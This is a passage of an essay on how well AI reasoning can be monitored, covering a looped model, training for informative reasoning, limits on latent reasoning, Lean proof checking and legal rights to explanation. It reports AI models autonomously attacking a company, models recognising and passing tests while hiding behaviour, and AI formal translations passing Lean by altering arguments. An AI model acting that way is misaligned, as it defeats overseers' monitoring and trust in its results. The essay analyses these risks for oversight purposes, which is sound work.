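These tests do not show that looping caused the decline, because Astra differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, asks whether the two are connected at all. According to the introduction to 机器之心's Chinese translation, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, his answer is that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less intermediate reasoning. In OpenAI's previous model family, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance,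 but nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

Raschka's example shows that short reasoning can be complete. But the system card measured how much evidence of misbehaviour the text contained, and making fewer mistakes would not necessarily cause a model to leave out more of that evidence. To find out what looping contributes, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether they use looping, and compare how well monitors can read their reasoning.

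Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that many critics were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

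The opponents had recently agreed on a good deal. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was also a co-author. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored and to report the results. Constantin notes that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Korbak and colleagues left open how large a fall in the results should stop a developer from going ahead.

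### Better models need fewer words

Pachocki also said in September that monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Two months later, his company, OpenAI, published evidence for this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examines how well models do without written reasoning and how well they can control how their reasoning text looks. Models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training did better without written reasoning.

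Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower this number whatever architecture they use, because it generally goes with greater ability.

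The formula for the minimum number of tokens, *S*/*D*, suggests why this would make reasoning harder to monitor. Most of the argument about Astra concerned *D*, the depth, but a better model can also reduce *S*, the number of steps it needs. A model that has learned a useful theorem can apply it in a few steps where a weaker model has to derive it, and one that recognizes a standard programming problem can go almost directly to the solution. Halving *S* lowers the minimum as much as doubling *D*, and a rule about architecture would not prevent it.

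draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The connection is a correlation, but a plausible one, since a model that predicts text better has presumably learned more of what it would otherwise have to work out.

OpenAI also found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without words. Pachocki was therefore right that monitoring would get harder anyway, but architecture can add to the problem. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a monitor can use whatever it writes. Even so, OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

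The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports the same trend. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers may be able to win back some of what they lose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning reveals what it will answer. For a question *X*, reasoning *Z* and output *O*, they try to increase

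*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

which is how much someone who already knows the question learns about the output by reading the reasoning. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same question several times. They then compare how probable each answer is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all the pieces of reasoning. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.2, the reasoning says a lot about the answer. If they are equal, the answer would have been just as likely whatever the model had written.

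The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also discourages the model from changing the answer it gives after a particular text, so that the model cannot raise its score by giving words new private meanings. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model does not learn to tailor its reasoning to a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for short answers as well as correct ones, to produce the kind of model a cost-conscious developer might want. After 200 training steps, its reasoning on difficult science questions was a third as long as before. They then applied their own method to this model.

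| Version of the model | Median reasoning on science questions | Science accuracy | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 681 tokens | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| Trained to be brief | 230 tokens | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| Then trained to be informative | 311 tokens | 46.6% | 64.2% |

Readability was measured as the geometric mean of Emmons and colleagues' legibility and coverage grades, √(legibility × coverage). On the science questions, brevity lowered it from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training for informativeness recovered 56% of that loss while keeping about four-fifths of the token savings. On the mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%.

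Most of the readable text apparently helped the model reach correct answers, because accuracy fell when the model wrote less. In this experiment, keeping the reasoning readable required more computing power but did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers applied their method to the original model, its accuracy on these tests also stayed about the same or improved.

Anwar and colleagues also tried simply rewarding the model whose output had been shortened for writing more, and this worked about as well. Much of the recovery may therefore come from the added length.

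Other results are harder to attribute to longer reasoning. The researchers applied their method to a smaller model that had not been trained to be brief, using three collections of harmful requests. Another language model read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. On one collection, the method raised the predictor's balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the average length of the reasoning fell from 482 to 429 tokens. Rewarding length instead lowered balanced accuracy to 58.6%. On the other two collections, the method raised balanced accuracy by about five points.

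Training a model to write informative text worked badly without the part of training that keeps its answers stable. When Anwar and colleagues removed that part, the shortened model wrote about 1,900 tokens per science question on average and got only 27% right. Its reasoning also received worse grades than when that part was kept.

The method has a limit that better base models will make more important. The reasoning can't reveal more about the output than the question leaves uncertain. In symbols,

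*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) ≤ *H*(*O* | *X*)

where *H* is how uncertain the output is to someone who knows only the question. If a model can solve a problem silently and always gives the same answer, this uncertainty is close to zero, and the training has almost nothing to reward. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the gains will survive further training, particularly as models do more without written reasoning. Their evidence shows that developers can make existing reasoning more useful, but it does not show that they can stop the need for it from shrinking.

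### A ban or a limit on latent reasoning

Some critics want companies to agree never to trade readable reasoning for performance. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Hashim reports that some researchers see even a small step as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want to establish a norm that no company gives up any readability. A firm rule would protect careful companies from competitors who gain an advantage by giving up readability little by little.

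Korbak and colleagues make the more flexible request that developers consider how each design decision affects monitoring. A developer could then accept a small loss in monitoring for a large benefit, but small losses add up. If each of five successive releases keeps 95% of its predecessor's monitoring score, the fifth keeps only 77% of the original score, even though no single drop looks alarming.

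A ban on recurrent depth would be easy to state, but it would forbid a model that passes twice through 60 layers while allowing an ordinary model with 120, although both can take the same number of steps before writing a token. A ban on all latent reasoning would be too broad, since every transformer does some reasoning inside its layers between tokens.

A ceiling on depth would make more sense. It would allow modest looping but rule out designs that feed internal numbers back indefinitely, as in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. A firm rule is most useful against such designs, because a model with no limit could carry out a long plan without writing any text. Pachocki's factor of two would be a ceiling of this kind if OpenAI committed to it for future models.

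A ceiling would not address models that need fewer steps, so developers would also need a minimum score on monitoring tests. They should set it relative to a fixed earlier model, rather than the latest one, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. If a model scored below the minimum, the developer might have to train it further to make its reasoning informative, or use a smaller model that thinks longer. OpenAI warns that models may recognize the tests and that results may not carry over to real use. Still, a minimum score would limit the loss of readability whether it came from looping or from better training.

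Neither rule would mean much if only the developer could check it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data from OpenAI's 2025 tests and the code for its main score, so other researchers can run many of the same tests. But researchers need the model's original reasoning to run them, and some companies show users only a summary. Emmons and colleagues could grade only models whose full reasoning they could access. To check a ceiling on depth, an outsider would also need to know how many times a model passes through its layers, which OpenAI had not disclosed when the dispute over Astra began.

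## When can an answer be accepted without following the reasoning?

If models write out less of their reasoning, people will more often have to judge an answer without knowing how the model reached it. One way is to check the answer itself. Anyone told that 8,051 equals 83 times 97 can multiply the two numbers, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. The other way is to rely on a track record. A doctor may accept a model's diagnosis because its earlier ones were usually right, although nobody has checked this one. A track record is a good guide only while the model and the cases stay much the same.

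Checks as easy as multiplication are rare. A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof, and mathematicians traditionally checked a proof by following it. The four-colour theorem was the first famous result whose proof nobody could follow from beginning to end.

### Tymoczko and the Martian

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

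Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So no map needs five colours. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand.

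The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. A person can go through a traditional proof step by step. Part of this proof required trusting a computer, and the evidence that a computer works properly comes from experience. Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem partly by experiment.

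Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. At first, Simon gives proofs that other Martians can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to check, and the others accept "Simon says" as a justification.

Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is valid, not what makes it valid. On that view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way of checking proofs but did not change the idea of a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that a long calculation on paper also depends on trusting whoever did it, so if computers bring experience into mathematics, calculation by hand had already done so. Secco and Pereira (2017) argue that some of the supposed problems disappear once people distinguish proofs from experiments as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein did.

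The replies weaken Tymoczko's claim about what a proof is, but his Martian example still illustrates a real danger, because Simon's listeners can rely only on his record. Appel and Haken's readers were in a slightly better position, since they could inspect the program or write their own, but a mistake in a program written for one theorem can easily go unnoticed. In 2005 Georges Gonthier reduced that risk by completing a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify.

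### A small program that checks large proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, whereas everything must be written out in Lean.

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A long proof consists of a great many such functions, nested inside one another. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, must confirm that each function receives the right kind of input.

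People therefore do not need to trust whatever found the proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the program that produces a proof can be as complicated as anyone likes, because the kernel still checks the complete proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider this division between a small trusted checker and an untrusted author a natural fit for AI. Even if a model finds a proof through reasoning that people would not recognize, a sound kernel will reject the proof if it is invalid.

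The kernel itself can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with help from AI and published in July 2026. The conjecture states that a number will always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. It also passed a week-old copy of a second, independently written kernel by exploiting an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

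Lean has since gained more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one and proved it consistent, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The software that turns the kernel into a running program could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to pass checks by several programs built in different ways.

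Some shortcuts bypass the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted with its usual tick marks. The proof relied on an option that lets Lean accept the result of a compiled program, and the program gave a different answer from Lean's definition about what a piece of text contained. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction. A command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed the trick.

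The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that might be deliberately misleading. For these, it recommends that someone trustworthy write the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted assumptions, and passes checks by several kernels.

### Has Lean proved the right thing?

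A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward translation of this into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

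That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is worse. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately used a subtraction in place of the requirement that the two primes add up to the target. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the statement for every even target from 6 upwards, and the proof passed all six kernel checks.

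An expert would probably spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but other statements are much longer. One proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Someone has to read those definitions, though this takes far less work than reading a proof of several million lines.

A formal proof can also be correct but cover less than the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, comes with a checked proof of one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could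 easily have assumed it did.

The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December shows that checking one result in a release doesn't verify the others. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also conclude that infinitely many such spaces exist, and that result needs a separate check.

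*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the result, so the AI can pass by changing the argument. It shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. A formal proof still establishes its own statement, whatever the written proof contains. But people who read the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that Lean never checked, much as a chain of thought can describe a calculation the model did not perform.

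### Accepted first, understood later

A result about 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, shows machine checking at its most useful. A puzzle is a formula with *n* variables, each true or false. The formula joins many short conditions with "and", and each condition joins three variables or their opposites with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Anyone can check a proposed choice quickly, but trying all of them takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT would need exponential time, at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

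In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is *n* times a quantity that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. This happens extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving the hidden constant aside, the quantity is about 0.97 when *n* is a million and does not fall to 0.13 until *n* has some 3,000 digits. Nobody could have discovered the algorithm's advantage by timing it on real formulas. Only a proof could establish it, and Lean checked one with a slightly weaker bound.

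Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month after the announcement, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed readers to an even simpler one. People accepted the result before they could follow the reasons for it. A rule requiring recognizable reasons before acceptance would have delayed this process without adding certainty, though it might have encouraged clearer writing.

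Human proofs are not always a safer standard, since some are so long that few people could hope to check them in full. One example is the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a set of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About a hundred mathematicians completed the classification in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) uses this history to examine how much mathematics depends on trust and consensus.

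Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as mistakes in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) states that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached the result by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians could in principle follow every step of the published proof, yet they missed a mistake that a machine check exposed.

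The formal version is 43.1 million lines long, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard wrote in Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the theorem's list. He regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition dropped a group from the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof could exist. The proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad in the same way, because extra groups might get onto the list without making that claim harder to prove.

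### What is missing from a proof nobody understands

As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls that when his adviser stopped him to ask for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood it only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

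The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the unease over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought people also wanted to understand why four colours are enough. Thomas, who helped produce a simpler computer proof of the theorem, wrote that it was still not fully understood.

This kind of understanding has practical uses in mathematics. Researchers had derived many other results from the exponential time hypothesis, mostly showing that particular problems are hard. When the hypothesis was refuted, those results lost their support, but some may still be true. To find out which, researchers need to know how the new algorithm works and where it stops working, which they could not learn from a bare certificate that the hypothesis is false. For example, Fortnow explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the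 travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

Formalizing a known proof does not necessarily improve understanding of the mathematics. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who held a five-year grant to do the same job, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that the result teaches nothing about mathematics but reveals a great deal about what formalization can now do.

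These losses are a reason to keep looking for better explanations, but not to reject a checked theorem in the meantime, because its truth does not depend on whether anyone understands it.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors cannot prove that a treatment will help the next patient, so they rely on records of how it has worked before. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they should treat AI the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though how it works is still uncertain. London concluded that showing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it produces its results.

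A plausible explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, American doctors commonly gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such heartbeats were a warning of sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But in a randomized trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

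The comparison between drugs and models has weak points. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, while a test of a diagnostic model often measures only whether its answers match old records. Pneumonia models did well on old records even though they rated asthma patients as low-risk. An aspirin tablet is also the same in every hospital, but a model's performance may depend on the scanner or on how staff fill in a form.

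People can follow a drug's history even when they can't fully explain how it works. *The Legibility Problem*, by the computational biologist Matthew Carter, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug. Its mechanism is still not fully understood after some 70 years of use, but the drug emerged from herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. London's examples therefore support accepting an unexplained model after trials that measure patients' health in conditions like those of real use, but not because it scored well on a collection of images.

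In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered a more general defence based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if there are good signs that the system is reliable. These include tests of the software and its predictions, checks that small changes in its assumptions do not substantially change the results, expert knowledge, and a history of success in similar uses. They add that a justified belief does not determine what to do, so doctors must still deliberate about treatment.

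Any reliabilist has to explain which process must be reliable. In 1998 the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that every belief comes from many processes at once, some described broadly and some narrowly, and that each may have a different rate of success. For example, the pneumonia network that recognized hospitals did better on the two hospital systems it was trained on combined than within either of them or in Indiana. Someone deciding how far to trust it on a particular patient must determine which of these results applies, and that depends partly on what the network is responding to.

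Durán and Jongsma could reply that users should go by the system's accuracy on the cases most like the one at hand. But two X-rays that look alike to a radiologist may differ in a trace left by the scanner, and the network may depend on that trace. A radiologist who doesn't know the network's reasons can only guess which differences matter, or test many of them.

### Three million trials

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate *p* could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 10,000 passed tests, for example, it could be 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% and taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

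| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 8,200 years |

One failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million.

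Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far. If the developer changed the software during that time, the earlier miles would count fully only if the change did not affect safety.

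Repeating the same trial adds little evidence. Suppose the three million trials consist of 3,000 situations, each tried 1,000 times, and the system either always fails or always succeeds in a given situation. The tester then has only as much evidence as 3,000 trials would give, which is enough to rule out failure rates above one in a thousand but not lower ones.

These numbers are manageable for everyday failures. A mail filter that wrongly blocks one message in a thousand is a nuisance, and its users would soon notice. A system that could cause a disaster needs a far lower failure rate, and it cannot safely build a long track record because the first failure may be the disaster. Testers can use simulations, but they have to trust that the simulation includes the conditions that would make the system fail.

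### Where the record stops

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a share *q* of real cases belongs to a setting absent from the trials. The trials place no limit on the failure rate in that setting, so the most that anyone can infer about the overall rate is

overall failure rate ≤ 3/*n* + *q*

If a system passes three million trials without an error, but one real case in a thousand comes from a new setting, the bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. More of the same trials would hardly lower it, so the tester has to try the new setting, which requires knowing about it, or find a reason to expect the system to work there. The evidence on scanners and hospitals suggests that such a reason usually comes from knowing the source of the system's patterns.

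A system that behaves differently when tested causes a worse problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official tests were real measurements, but they provided almost no evidence about emissions in normal driving.

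Some AI models can also tell tests from real use, and nobody has to program them to do so. Suppose a model recognizes a share *d* of its tests and never fails those. The other tests are the only informative ones, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *d*)*n*)

If *d* is 99%, three million clean tests only rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, and if *d* is 100%, they rule out nothing. The tester usually doesn't know *d*, and a model that hid its behaviour well would make *d* hard to measure.

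An answer with a formally checked proof can be accepted without following the model's reasoning, because the check examines the proof itself and does not depend on the model behaving the same way next time. Even a model that knows Lean will check its work can pass only by supplying a valid proof of the statement it was given, exploiting a bug in every kernel used, or benefiting from a mistake in the statement. The check covers only the statement that was proved. Engineers can prove that a program never divides by zero, but nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a diagnosis to be right or for an assistant to act in its user's interest.

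### Discoveries that no institution can use

Checks and records both work only if people can at least state the answer and use it. Carter worries that people may lose this ability. Scientific discoveries become useful only once laboratories, clinics and regulators can turn them into treatments, materials or policies. AI systems that do research may express results in concepts people do not share, especially if the systems communicate mainly with one another. Carter fears that valuable discoveries will then go unused in a mass of output that no institution can interpret.

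Carter distinguishes understanding a theory that an AI system produces from seeing how the system works. A fully transparent system could still produce a theory that nobody understands. Chess players face a milder version of this problem, since they trust engines whose best moves sometimes make no sense to them. But an engine's move is always a legal move that anyone can play, while a new scientific theory may not take a familiar form.

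Metformin is a counterexample to Carter's conclusion that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. A regulator can test a drug if it knows the substance, the dose, the patients and the outcome to measure. A model could supply all four in plain language without explaining why the drug should work. The claim has to be recognizable to humans, but the reasons behind it don't have to be until the trial is over.

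Carter's worry is stronger when the claim is unfamiliar. Mathematicians already need thousands of lines of definitions to state some theorems in Lean. If an AI invented a concept whose definition ran to millions of lines, a kernel could verify theorems about it, but people would not know what the theorems meant. Teaching sometimes helps, as it did when grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero. Carter proposes a "translation layer" to do this teaching, including systems built to explain discoveries and public collections where people can question them.

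The number of results is a more immediate difficulty. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in one night. If each took two weeks to check, one specialist would need about 28 years. Aaronson (2026) was still struggling to digest the earlier results when news of the refuted hypothesis arrived three weeks later.

Mathematicians can hand much of this checking to Lean, but medical researchers have to test drugs on patients, which takes time and money. A research centre that could run 20 trials a year would need 500 years to test 10,000 unexplained candidates, so it has to choose which to test first. Even an incomplete explanation of why a candidate might work can help with that choice.

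## Are people owed reasons they can recognize?

A bank can test a credit model against its repayment records and be satisfied without knowing why the model works. A rejected applicant cannot see those records, and good overall performance doesn't show whether the model was wrong about her. She may want to correct an error, improve her chances next time, or find out whether the bank treated her unfairly. American and European law both give her a right to some explanation, but neither guarantees her a reason that she can see as relevant.

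### What an American lender must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the purpose as making lending decisions more transparent and protecting applicants. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

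The *Comment for 1002.9* is an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B. It requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must give the real reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The agency's example is "age of automobile".

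American law therefore requires the stated reason to be true, even if the person wouldn't recognize it as a reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of the age of her car, a notice citing her income instead would make more sense to her but would be illegal.

The CFPB once drew a stricter conclusion. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick the nearest item on its sample list of reasons if that item did not match the real reason. It added that a general phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague when particular purchases had counted against someone.

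The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This did not repeal Regulation B's requirement to give specific, accurate reasons, and a lender that cannot identify its model's reasons still has no obvious way to comply. But the agency no longer says explicitly that lenders may not use such a model.

On its face, Regulation B's notice requirement governs disclosure. It restricts the model only indirectly, because a lender that can't identify the reasons for a refusal will struggle to comply. A lender that can name a factor may use it, however odd, unless another rule, such as the ban on racial discrimination, forbids it.

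### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European data protection law entitles people to a broader explanation, at least when the decision is automated. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer her score and said it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. That information suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. Another court was later asked to enforce that finding and wanted to know what the company had to hand over. A court-appointed expert proposed that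 it disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check hers against.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the law gave the customer a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not excuse itself by saying that its calculations were complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

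The CJEU based this on people's rights under the GDPR to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It reasoned that people cannot fully use those rights without understanding why the decision went against them. Trade secrets do not remove the right to an explanation. A company that wants to protect one must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

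The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a credit agency can't avoid it just by leaving the final decision to its client. The CJEU had already addressed this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract.

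The ruling is mainly about disclosure. The GDPR allows automated decisions only in certain cases and generally bars basing them on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, but it does not prohibit a factor merely because people cannot see its relevance. A company that uses such a factor has to explain it in plain language, which may be difficult.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with help from an AI system. It covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness, except those used to run critical infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the conditions, which are that the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person affected must consider it harmful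 to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86, the Act's right to explanation, in December 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, moving three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. But the right to explanation is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), which the postponement does not mention.

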